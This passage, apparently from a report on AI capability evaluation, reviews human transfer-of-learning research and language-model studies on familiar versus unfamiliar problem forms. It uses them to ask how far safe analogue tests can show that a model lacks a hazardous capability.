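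*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis of this research. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, and a second-order one averages meta-analyses. It covered 21,968 participants and included trials of video games, chess, music lessons and exercise games as well as working-memory training. The researchers measured transfer with Hedges' *g*, the trained group's extra gain in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.30 puts the average trained person at about the 62nd percentile of the control group.

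Sala and colleagues adjusted the results for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones, and for the *placebo effect*, in which people do better because they expect to. Publication bias is a serious problem here because most trials were small, with a median of about 20 people in each group. A trial of that size will usually detect an effect only if it is as large as 0.8 or 0.9, so the published results of small trials are likely to be exaggerated. To reduce the placebo effect, the researchers repeated the analysis with only those trials whose control group also did something mentally demanding.

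Near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks, had an average *g* of 0.30. This fell to 0.21 after correction for publication bias, and to 0.19 when the researchers also excluded trials without a demanding control activity. With both adjustments, the effect ranged from 0.14 in adults to 0.49 in typically developing children. Far transfer, to abilities such as reasoning and language, was small or absent before any correction. With both adjustments, it averaged zero and did not vary between programmes or age groups.

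Even the near transfer is too weak to be a useful sign of training. Suppose an evaluator compares a trained person with an untrained one, from groups that had the same average scores beforehand, and guesses that the one with the higher memory score is the trained one. At a *g* of 0.19, the guess will be right about 55% of the time. With reasoning scores, it will be right half the time. If practice on a hazardous task spread no further than this in AI models, an analogue without the practised steps would give almost no evidence of whether a model had practised.

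Hedges' *g* does not measure how much people improved at the exercises, so it cannot be compared with the percentages that Singley and Anderson calculated for text editors. Low transfer may mean that a skill did not carry over or that people gained little skill from the exercises.

Later reviews have mostly supported Sala and colleagues. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, examined 50 studies of a commercial memory programme and estimated far transfer at close to zero. In a newer review, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala argue that apparent differences in how well programmes work may be due to chance. Paap, Majoubi and colleagues, in *Bilingualism, like other types of brain training, does not produce far transfer*, compare Gobet and Sala's updated analysis with research on whether speaking two languages improves mental control, and conclude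 that neither brain training nor bilingualism produces far transfer. These reviews are not independent, since Sala and Gobet worked on several of them and Paap and colleagues build on their results. The more favourable *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* (2019) pools 27 experiments with 1,130 people and reports significant but small gains.

Sala and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition". They analysed programmes that aim to raise general ability through a narrow set of exercises, and measured outcomes only immediately after training. Their results provide little evidence about what happens when people study a broad range of material for years.

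### Schooling, programming and a reading programme

A 2018 review by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that schooling raises scores on intelligence tests, and a 2019 review by Scherer and colleagues found that learning to program improves performance on other cognitive tasks. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, cite both reviews among the evidence that far transfer occurs. But they also cite meta-analyses that found no significant far transfer from training in music or mental control, and they warn that some positive results may be false.

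Schooling differs from brain training in ways that could explain the contrast. It lasts for years and covers many subjects, and pupils spend much of that time on vocabulary, arithmetic and written puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The tests may therefore be closer to schoolwork than their name implies. Programming and mathematics also share some steps, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each one. Placebo effects are a concern here too, because a class trying something new, such as programming, may work harder for that reason alone.

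Gilbert and Kim studied a trial in which the source of the transfer is easier to trace. The Model of Reading Engagement (MORE) teaches young children to read through science and social studies lessons. It builds general ideas and vocabulary that pupils can use on new texts, and it includes books for the home and a practice app. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools in a city in the south-eastern United States, with 2,870 participating first-grade pupils, to MORE or their usual lessons. During the pandemic every pupil received the third-grade lessons online, so the trial compares three years of MORE with one.

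MORE improved third-grade reading by 0.13 standard deviations and, 14 months after the programme ended, fourth-grade mathematics by 0.14. These effects are small. They are unlikely to be due to the programme schools having stronger pupils, because those schools had started slightly behind in both subjects. The gain in mathematics was as large as the gain in reading, which is surprising if the two are distant tasks.

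To find out how much of the gain in mathematics came through reading, Gilbert and Kim used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Among otherwise similar pupils, those who were one standard deviation better at reading in third grade were 0.56 better at mathematics in fourth grade. Multiplying this by the programme's effect on reading gives the part that came through reading:

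$$0.126 \times 0.56 \approx 0.07.$$

The remaining effect was 0.08, so reading accounted for about half of the total. That share is uncertain, because Gilbert and Kim's 95% confidence interval for the part that came through reading runs from 0.02 to 0.12, or about 13% to 81% of the total.

The random assignment of schools also does not cover this step of the analysis. It supports the claim that MORE improved both subjects, but pupils were not randomly assigned to become better readers. Some other trait, such as the ability to concentrate, could have improved both their reading and their mathematics. Gilbert and Kim calculated that the link between the two would stop being statistically significant if such a trait had a correlation of about 0.34 with each subject, beyond what earlier test scores and family background already explain. They regard that as a high threshold, but a trait could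 reach it. A meta-analysis they cite found a correlation of 0.37 between mental control and school performance, though that figure does not allow for earlier scores.

The link through reading is plausible because the mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, and the forms the state has released contain no plain arithmetic. In one question, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to find Thursday's order. The calculation is a single subtraction, but a pupil who reads "more" as an instruction to add will get it wrong. A reading programme could therefore raise scores on this test without teaching any mathematics. This fits an earlier trial by Fuchs and colleagues, described by Gilbert and Kim, in which lessons in reading comprehension improved children's performance on mathematical word problems by about half a standard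 deviation.

Whether this counts as far transfer depends on the definition. Gilbert and Kim treat the half of the gain that came through reading as the best measure of far transfer, because pupils applied their reading skills in a new subject. They acknowledge that on a stricter view, reading a word problem is still reading, so this half would be closer to near transfer. Only the other half could then be evidence of a more general improvement. Gilbert and Kim do not know what caused it, but they found that neither pupils' enjoyment of reading nor their social and emotional skills accounted for it.

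In an analysis they call exploratory, Gilbert and Kim found that the gain in mathematics came through the broad reading skills that state tests measure. Once they accounted for the state tests, the tests that MORE's designers had written to match their own lessons added no significant predictive power. If the pattern holds, learning about one science topic helped pupils' mathematics less than learning to read better in general. The length of a programme may also matter. In another study that Gilbert and Kim cite, a school reading curriculum had no effect on mathematics after one year but raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations after two.

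Subject names are a poor guide to how much two tasks share. The market children's daily work and their school test were both arithmetic, yet half of the children who could do the work failed the test. MORE, a reading programme, improved mathematics scores, apparently in large part because the mathematics test required so much reading. An evaluator who calls an analogue a test of "chemistry" or "hacking" has likewise said little about which steps it shares with the hazardous task. Finding out would take results for each question. Gilbert and Kim did not have these for the state mathematics test, so they could not check whether pupils in MORE gained more on word problems than on plain calculations, as their explanation predicts.

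## Correlations between people's scores on different tasks

Training trials show whether practice on one task improves performance on another, but an evaluator mainly needs to know whether a score on one task predicts the score on another. Psychologists study this in people by giving a group two tests and calculating the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. A negative correlation means people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

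### Correlation as a check on transfer

Thorndike and Woodworth remarked in 1901 that correlations offered a "much neater" way to study transfer than training people and testing them again. If practice on one task improves performance on another, and people have practised the first to different degrees, those who are good at the first should tend to be good at the second. A lack of correlation therefore counts against transfer. But Thorndike and Woodworth warned that a correlation does not establish transfer, because people with an inborn capacity for one task may also have one for the other.

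They cited two colleagues whose results seemed to support their view that skills are narrow. Clark Wissler had found no considerable correlation among the mental tests that Columbia University gave its students, and Naomi Norsworthy had found none between how accurately people spotted misspelled words and how accurately they multiplied.

But a low correlation can also come from poor measurement. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman correlated 24 village schoolchildren's ability to detect small differences with each of three senses with three people's ratings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman put the probable error of that average at about 0.02. This is too small, because all nine correlations came from the same children, and a single correlation of 0.38 from 24 children has a standard error of about 0.18.

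He then estimated what the correlation would have been without errors of measurement:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the *reliabilities* of the two measures, meaning how well two measurements of the same thing agree. With both at 0.64, the correlation rises from 0.38 to about 0.60. Spearman had repeated measurements for only one kind of intelligence grading and had to assume that the others were equally reliable. A second method gave 0.54, and he adopted that lower figure.

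Evaluators should be wary of correlations corrected for measurement error. These estimate how strongly two abilities are related, but evaluators have to predict from a model's actual score, which includes that error.

### The general factor

People's scores on different mental tests are usually positively correlated. Spearman explained this by a *general factor*, a single ability that every test draws on to some extent. A test's correlation with the factor is its *loading*, and if two tests share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), there is wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and more specific abilities below it.

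The pattern does not prove that the mind contains one general ability. Suppose instead that it has a very large number of small, independent elements and that each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses 36% of the elements and another 25%, they will share about 9%, and if all the elements matter equally, their scores will correlate at

$$\frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.25}} = 0.30.$$

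Two tests with general-factor loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 would have the same correlation. Thorndike's identical elements could therefore produce a general factor too.

If tests correlate because they share elements, practising one should help somewhat with the other, as long as the practice improves the shared elements. If they correlate because of a general capacity that practice does not change, practising one should not help with the other at all. The correlations are the same either way, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

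In Spearman's illustration, two people own shares in the same company, so their wealth tends to rise and fall together, but a bonus at work would make one of them richer without changing the other's wealth. Memory and reasoning seem to be related in a similar way. People with better working memory tend to reason better, but the memory training that Sala and colleagues reviewed did not improve reasoning.

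### Predicting how people will do a job

Employers have to predict how applicants will perform in a job they have not yet started. Some give *work-sample tests*, where applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a machine. Others give tests of general mental ability, which look nothing like most jobs. A selection test's *validity* is the correlation between scores on the test and later job performance.

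For two decades the standard validity figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for ability tests. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) revised most of the 1998 figures downwards.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Value that about a tenth of settings fall below |
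|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The dispute is mainly about *range restriction*. If a firm hires only the top-scoring half of its applicants, the spread of scores among its employees falls to about 60% of the spread among applicants. The correlation also shrinks, because the firm never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If $r$ is the correlation among all applicants and $u$ is the spread among employees as a fraction of the spread among applicants, the correlation among employees is

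$$r_{\text{employees}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.50 among applicants becomes 0.33 among employees when $u$ is 0.6. Researchers reverse this calculation to estimate validity for applicants.

Schmidt and Hunter started from an average observed correlation of 0.28 between ability test scores and ratings of job performance. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but reject the second. Nearly all of the employees in those studies had been hired without the test, so their scores were probably almost as spread out as applicants' scores. A correction that large would make sense only if the firms' actual hiring methods correlated at 0.80 or more with the test, and the highest such correlations the researchers could find were around 0.50.

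For work samples, a meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced an old narrative review. The average observed correlation between work-sample scores and performance was 0.26, which rose to 0.33 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance.

The figure for ability tests is even lower in more recent data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction.

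Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revision "flawed and misleading". They argue that if researchers leave range restriction uncorrected, one test may appear to predict better than another only because its scores were less restricted. This objection is strongest against the ranking of the methods. In a follow-up to the revision, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already conceded that restriction can matter in studies of existing employees, but only when firms hired very selectively using a method closely related to the test.

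A sample of the job itself predicts performance only about as well as a general test, partly because most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which reflect effort and teamwork as well as skill. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this *typical* performance from *maximum* performance, the best someone can do for a short time under observation, and expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better. In US Army research in the 1980s, general ability correlated at 0.43, before any correction, with soldiers' technical proficiency, which the researchers scored from hands-on tasks, knowledge tests and ratings. That is well above the 0.16 for overall job performance in recent studies, although the written knowledge tests may account for some of the difference.

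Inability arguments concern maximum performance, because an attacker needs the model to succeed only once. The low validity found in studies of ordinary jobs may therefore understate how well a good analogue could predict a hazardous capability. Evaluators can also combine tests. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six kinds of selection test would together have a validity of 0.61, well above that of any one of them.

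### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on a work-sample test with a validity of 0.33. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve, the best guess is that her performance will be 0.33 standard deviations above average, and the chance that it will be above average at all is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.33 \times 1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.33^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.35) \approx 64\%,$$

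where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Tossing a coin would give 50%. Even at Schmidt and Hunter's older figure of 0.54, the chance would be only 74%.

*What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) calculates what happens at a correlation of 0.25 when an employer wants people in the top quarter for performance and rejects everyone below a pass mark. Its figures convert directly into miss rates if the top quarter are counted as the capable people.

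| Share of applicants who pass | Miss rate | Chance that someone who fails is in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.64 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.84 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.91 | 24% |

Before the test, every applicant has a 25% chance of being in the top quarter. Failing a test that half of applicants pass lowers this only to 19%, and failing a harder one lowers it even less. If the correlation were 0.33, the figure for work-sample tests, the miss rate in the first row would still be about a third. Lowering the miss rate to 0.05 would require a correlation of about 0.84, far higher than that of any single selection test.

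In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld found that predictions for the middle 80% of people improved relatively little as correlations rose from 0.10 to 0.50.

A correlation is also the wrong summary for an inability argument because it treats both kinds of error alike. Suppose 100 people take each of two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
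| People who can do the task | 10 | 50 |
| People who pass the test | 50 | 10 |
| People who can do the task but fail the test | 0 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 0 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between passing and being able | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Test A resembles the easy analogue made of indispensable steps. Many people pass it without being able to do the task, but nobody who can do the task fails. Everyone who passes test B can do the task, but four out of five people who can do the task fail it. An evaluator who knew only that both correlations were 0.33 could not tell which test would support an inability argument. A study that checks an analogue against safe tasks should therefore report both the correlation and how many capable people or models failed the analogue.

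### Flight simulators

Student pilots practise on the ground because mistakes in the air can kill them. A simulator is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and researchers can measure its value because they can also observe the student flying. The usual measure is the *transfer effectiveness ratio*, the number of flight hours saved for each hour in the simulator:

$$\text{TER} = \frac{T_0 - T_s}{s}$$

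$T_0$ is the average flight time that students without simulator practice need to reach the standard, and $T_s$ is the average for students with $s$ hours of simulator practice.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1 trainer alongside lessons in a light aircraft. The table's last column gives the ratio for only the hours added since the previous row.

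| Simulator hours | Flight hours to pass the final check | Flight hours saved | TER | TER of the added hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three simulator hours saved more than an hour and a half of flying, but the last four hours together saved about 40 minutes. At 1972 prices of $16 an hour for the simulator and $22 for the aircraft, further simulator practice stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours.

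These averages include only students who passed, and the share who passed ranged from 59% in the 11-hour group to 93% in the 3-hour group. Differences that large could easily arise by chance in such small groups. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's flying reached a fixed standard of precision. The savings by this measure were similar, but they varied so much between students that the differences were no longer statistically significant.

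A transfer effectiveness ratio measures how much harmless practice helps with the dangerous task. It doesn't give a miss rate, which depends on whether someone who can already fly would do well in the simulator. The researchers came closer to measuring this in a 1969 experiment, in which predictions based on a student's first two hours in a ground trainer correlated at 0.50 with the hours the student needed to pass. Predictions based on two hours in the aircraft correlated at −0.22, which was not significantly different from zero. Weather and traffic may have made the early flights hard to judge, whereas a ground trainer gives every student the same conditions. A well-controlled analogue can therefore predict better than a brief look at the real task. But by Mõttus's figures, at a correlation of 0.50, only 55% of the students predicted to be in the fastest third would actually finish in it.

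The evidence is mixed on whether more realistic simulators train pilots better, as aviation trainers long assumed. In the 1969 experiment, 11 hours in an older trainer saved 9 flight hours, or 0.8 per trainer hour, and 11 hours in the newer GAT-1 saved 11, or 1.0 per trainer hour. When Povenmire and Roscoe used the GAT-1 again in a later study, the ratio on a comparable standard was 0.65. The GAT-1's results therefore differed more between the two studies than the two trainers' results differed in the 1969 experiment. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had been more enthusiastic when the GAT-1 was new, though chance could also explain the drop. A 2005 meta-analysis by Rantanen and Talleur found few differences between studies of training to fly by instruments and studies of training to fly by sight, which suggests that simulators can also teach the procedures of visual flight.

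The parts of a task that a simulator includes may matter more than how real it looks. Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, split a desktop flight simulation into component tasks. People who practised only the components improved at the full task, but less than people who practised the full task throughout. Goettl and Shute then measured *backward transfer*, the effect of practising the whole task on performance of its parts, and found that only some of the components were critical. Evaluators also need to reason from the whole task to its parts, because if people who have mastered the whole task are no better than others at a component, failing at that component isn't evidence that someone can't do the whole task.

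### Why the correlations may not hold for AI models

Correlations between people's scores come from large numbers of separate people, though they share similar brains, years of childhood and often similar schooling. There are far fewer AI models, and many are closely related, because developers build new models from earlier ones and train them on much of the same text. Twenty models from five families may provide little more evidence than five unrelated models. An observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 independent models, but about −0.68 to 0.96 with five, which is too wide to tell us much.

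Scores can also rise together because newer models are bigger and better trained. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size correlates with arithmetic, since older children have larger feet and more schooling. Spearman gave a formula for removing the influence of such a third factor. If two AI tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.90 with the amount of computing used in training, the remaining correlation is

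$$\frac{0.80 - 0.90 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.90^2)(1 - 0.90^2)}} \approx -0.05.$$

A model's score on the first test would then not help predict its score on the second once we knew the model's size. Researchers have found a general factor in AI benchmark scores too, and it may partly reflect how scores on different tests rise together as models get larger.

Range restriction weakens the correlation between tests among the newest models, which worry evaluators most. If two tests correlate at 0.80 across models of all ages, and the newest models' scores have 30% of the full spread, the correlation among the newest will be only about 0.37.

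People also learn in a fairly fixed order. Almost anyone who can design a virus experiment first learned school arithmetic and basic biology, so failing an easy test of those subjects is good evidence that a person cannot do the harder work. A model does not have to learn in that order, so it may be able to do the harder work even if it fails the easy test. A developer's later training can also improve one skill while leaving a related skill unchanged.

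Developers may also train a model on the test itself or on thousands of similar questions. Job applicants study for tests too, but they rarely have time for that much practice. Sackett and colleagues note that practice raises scores more on work samples and job knowledge tests than on ability tests. Like the college's vocabulary drill, training a model this way can inflate its scores. It can also cause false reassurance if evaluators use drilled models to set the pass mark. Suppose that drilled models able to do a safe version of the hazardous task score about 70 on the analogue, and the evaluators set the pass mark at 65. An equally able model that was never drilled might score 55, and the evaluators would wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

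## Language models given familiar problems in an unfamiliar form

Correlations across AI models are hard to interpret because the models differ in size, age and training all at once. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing the same model on two versions of a problem. They take a problem the model can probably solve, change its wording, symbols or setting while keeping its structure, and measure how far the score falls.

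A lower score on the new version may mean that the model's skill depends on the familiar form, or that the new version is harder for everyone, as some of the monster puzzles were. Good studies therefore also test people on both versions. If people do equally well on both and the model does not, extra difficulty is a less likely explanation.

The fall also sets a minimum for the miss rate, if the familiar version stands in for the hazardous task and the new version for the analogue. Suppose a model solves 85 of 100 problems in the familiar form and 48 in the new one. Even if all 48 are among the 85, the model has failed 37 problems that it could solve in the familiar form, which is 44% of them. If $F$ and $U$ are the scores on the familiar and unfamiliar versions,

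$$\text{miss rate} \geq \frac{F - U}{F}.$$

### Letter strings in strange alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter devised a type of puzzle in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. If *ab* becomes *ac*, then *gh* should become *gi*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Solvers need almost no knowledge, and a researcher can rewrite the puzzle using any ordered list of symbols. In a list where # comes after ^, for example, "! ^" becomes "! #".

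In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave 62 adults, 42 children aged 7 to 9 and four language models the same five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The last column applies the formula to the Latin and symbol scores.

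| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Minimum miss rate, Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | 0% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 60% | 39% | 14% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 79% | 74% | 27% | 66% |

GPT-4o, Llama and Claude all did at least as well as the children when the problems used the Latin alphabet, but every model did worse than the children when the problems used symbols. People's scores did not fall when the problems switched to symbols.

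To find out why, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Claude did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so it could perform the step that the symbol puzzles required but often failed to use it. Llama did badly with symbols on this simpler task too, so it seems to have been unable to perform the step. An evaluator who saw only the puzzle scores could not tell these two kinds of failure apart.

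To be fair to the models, Stevenson and colleagues used the best of five wordings of the question and kept earlier puzzles in view so that a model could learn as it went, as people could. But they also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to work through the puzzle. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

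Other experiments on models of that period found the same weakness. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that in a study by Lewis and Mitchell, which included scrambled alphabets and symbols, 136 people solved an average of 75.3% of the puzzles, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) finds the failure telling because the models had seen the ordinary alphabet, and probably puzzles of this kind, in training. According to *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), a smaller Llama model became steadily less accurate as the alphabet departed further from its usual order.

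Some researchers dispute this reading. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that tests with altered alphabets are evidence of analogical reasoning in models. It cites research on how a task's incidental demands can hide smaller models' abilities. Finding the next item in a strange list is such a demand, and Llama's results suggest that it affects performance. The dispute changes little for an inability argument, since a capable model that fails because of an incidental demand has still failed the test.

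### A lock that works like the last one

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a more elaborate invented puzzle, a simulated room with seven levers and a door. In each attempt the player may push two levers and then try the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three ways to open it. In some rooms one lever unlocks any of three others, and in the rest any of three levers unlocks the same final one. The positions and colours of the levers change from room to room, but the pattern can stay the same.

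Xiang and colleagues compared four models with 80 people from an experiment that Edmonds and colleagues published in 2018. They first tested each model in a single room, described in text, and then gave it a new room along with all three solutions to an earlier room with the same pattern. The table shows the average number of attempts.

| Solver | No earlier room | Earlier room with the same pattern | Change |
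|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | −18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10% |

Three of the models needed fewer attempts than people did in the first room, and DeepSeek needed about as many. But people benefited more from the earlier room, and sooner. Their attempts to find the first solution fell from 8.97 to 4.99, while no model improved significantly on the first solution. Gemini and DeepSeek improved only after finding one solution in the new room. Gemini's average for the next solution then fell from 3.30 attempts to 1.13, close to the minimum of one, and DeepSeek's fell from 7.52 to 5.57. GPT-5.2 and Claude showed no significant improvement at either stage.

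Gemini was the only model with a statistically significant gain overall, but Claude's gain was almost as large in percentage terms. Claude's results varied more, so a gain of that size could more easily have arisen by chance. Claude may well have transferred something that the study was too small to detect.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people had worked through an earlier room themselves, whereas the models read a list of its solutions. Since the levers move, knowing the pattern doesn't tell anyone which lever to push first, so part of the people's early gain may have come from practice with the task. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is qualitative and not a matter of scale. But they did not test the same model at different sizes, so their results can't rule out that scale matters.

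The form of the puzzle mattered more than the earlier room. When Xiang and colleagues showed the room only in pictures, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 39% in rooms with one initial lever and from 67% to 10% in the others. By the formula, pictures made it fail in at least 61% of the one-lever rooms and 85% of the other rooms that it could otherwise solve, although poor reading of images probably caused part of that loss. Gemini solved every room in every format.

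The pattern of the levers also changed which model looked stronger. GPT-5.2 solved all the rooms with one initial lever and 67% of the others, while Claude solved 68% and 87%. People succeeded 65% of the time with each pattern. An evaluator who had built only one version would have missed this reversal.

### Proofs, stories and altered mathematics

Researchers can also change the form of a logic problem by writing the same reasoning in a new notation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and repair proofs. Most of the proofs use a stripped-down language whose rules fit in a short prompt. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so remembered facts are of little help, and a program checks each step.

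Models with nearly equal scores on a familiar mathematics test differed enormously on one of the simpler proof-writing tasks.

| Model | MATH 500, a familiar test | Writing proofs in the new notation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Gemini's score did not fall, so unfamiliar notation does not lower every model's score. This comparison is looser than those with letter strings and levers because the two tests contain different problems. The other models' lower scores might reflect weaker logic rather than dependence on familiar notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that o4-mini scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly above o3, but only 6% on a harder proof-writing task, where o3 scored 22%.

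Arkoudas and Batzoglou read many of the errors as failures of near transfer, since the new language resembles others that the models met in training. Their checker ignores small slips in notation and finds the first step that is actually wrong. With its help, they found that leading models often plan a proof well but carry it out badly. Stricter marking would count a misplaced symbol as a lack of reasoning. Models also wrote steps into their proofs that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation, which again suggests that a model has knowledge it does not use. The hardest ProofGrid tasks remained far from solved when the study appeared, but they describe the progress since late 2024 as strikingly rapid.

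The gap between models and people is smaller on problems written in ordinary language. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) asked people and models which of two stories was truly analogous to a third. People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. The larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or exceeded that with an improved prompt, though four of the 18 problems were much harder for models than for people. In 78% of cases, the true analogy was also measurably closer to the original story than the other option was, so a solver could have scored well by judging overall similarity without working out the structure.

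In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and models had to come up with ideas by borrowing from an unrelated field. The models mostly borrowed a mechanism or a principle of organisation, while people mostly borrowed an appearance, which is the usual human weakness. One researcher scored all 1,400 ideas alone, so the result needs confirmation. Producing an idea that borrows a structure is also easier than solving a problem with only one right answer.

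*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) describes tests that vary problems in a controlled way. GSM-Symbolic makes new versions of school word problems from fixed templates. OMEGA separates problems that extend a known method, combine several methods or call for a new approach. The paper itself found that what models learn from worked solutions transfers more to problems that share a method than to problems that share a topic. In this respect models seem more like expert physicists, who sort problems by principle, than novices, who sort them by the objects involved. The paper cautions that a model learning from worked solutions and a person sorting problems are different processes.

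*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares how people and models extend grammatical patterns to new cases. The models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones, even though English speakers use the passive every day. A form therefore doesn't have to be unusual to lower a model's score.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

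Another kind of test keeps the concept the same but changes the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that broke it, and then acknowledged that they did not rhyme. They call this kind of failure *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

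Their theory explains why exams work for people. An *interpretation* of a concept is a rule $f$ that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore find a small set of questions, a *keystone*, that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

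The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They gave the wrong answer on about 27% of the recognition tasks, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a rate of 0.55 because they scale it so that 1 means guessing. Claude 3.5 did best at producing examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. Requiring some correct recognition answers as well as a definition only modestly improved the prediction of later success.

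Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. In another procedure, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the grades were wrong. The researchers call the resulting rate a lower bound on potemkins, but it also counts slips such as arithmetic errors as misunderstandings of a concept.

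The study doesn't measure how models compare with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, and they assume that anybody who can define a concept can use it. Research on human transfer gives reason to doubt that assumption. The Delhi pupils knew the school methods of arithmetic but still struggled at a pretend stall, and plenty of people who can define a sonnet could not write one. Models may be worse than people at using concepts they can define, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

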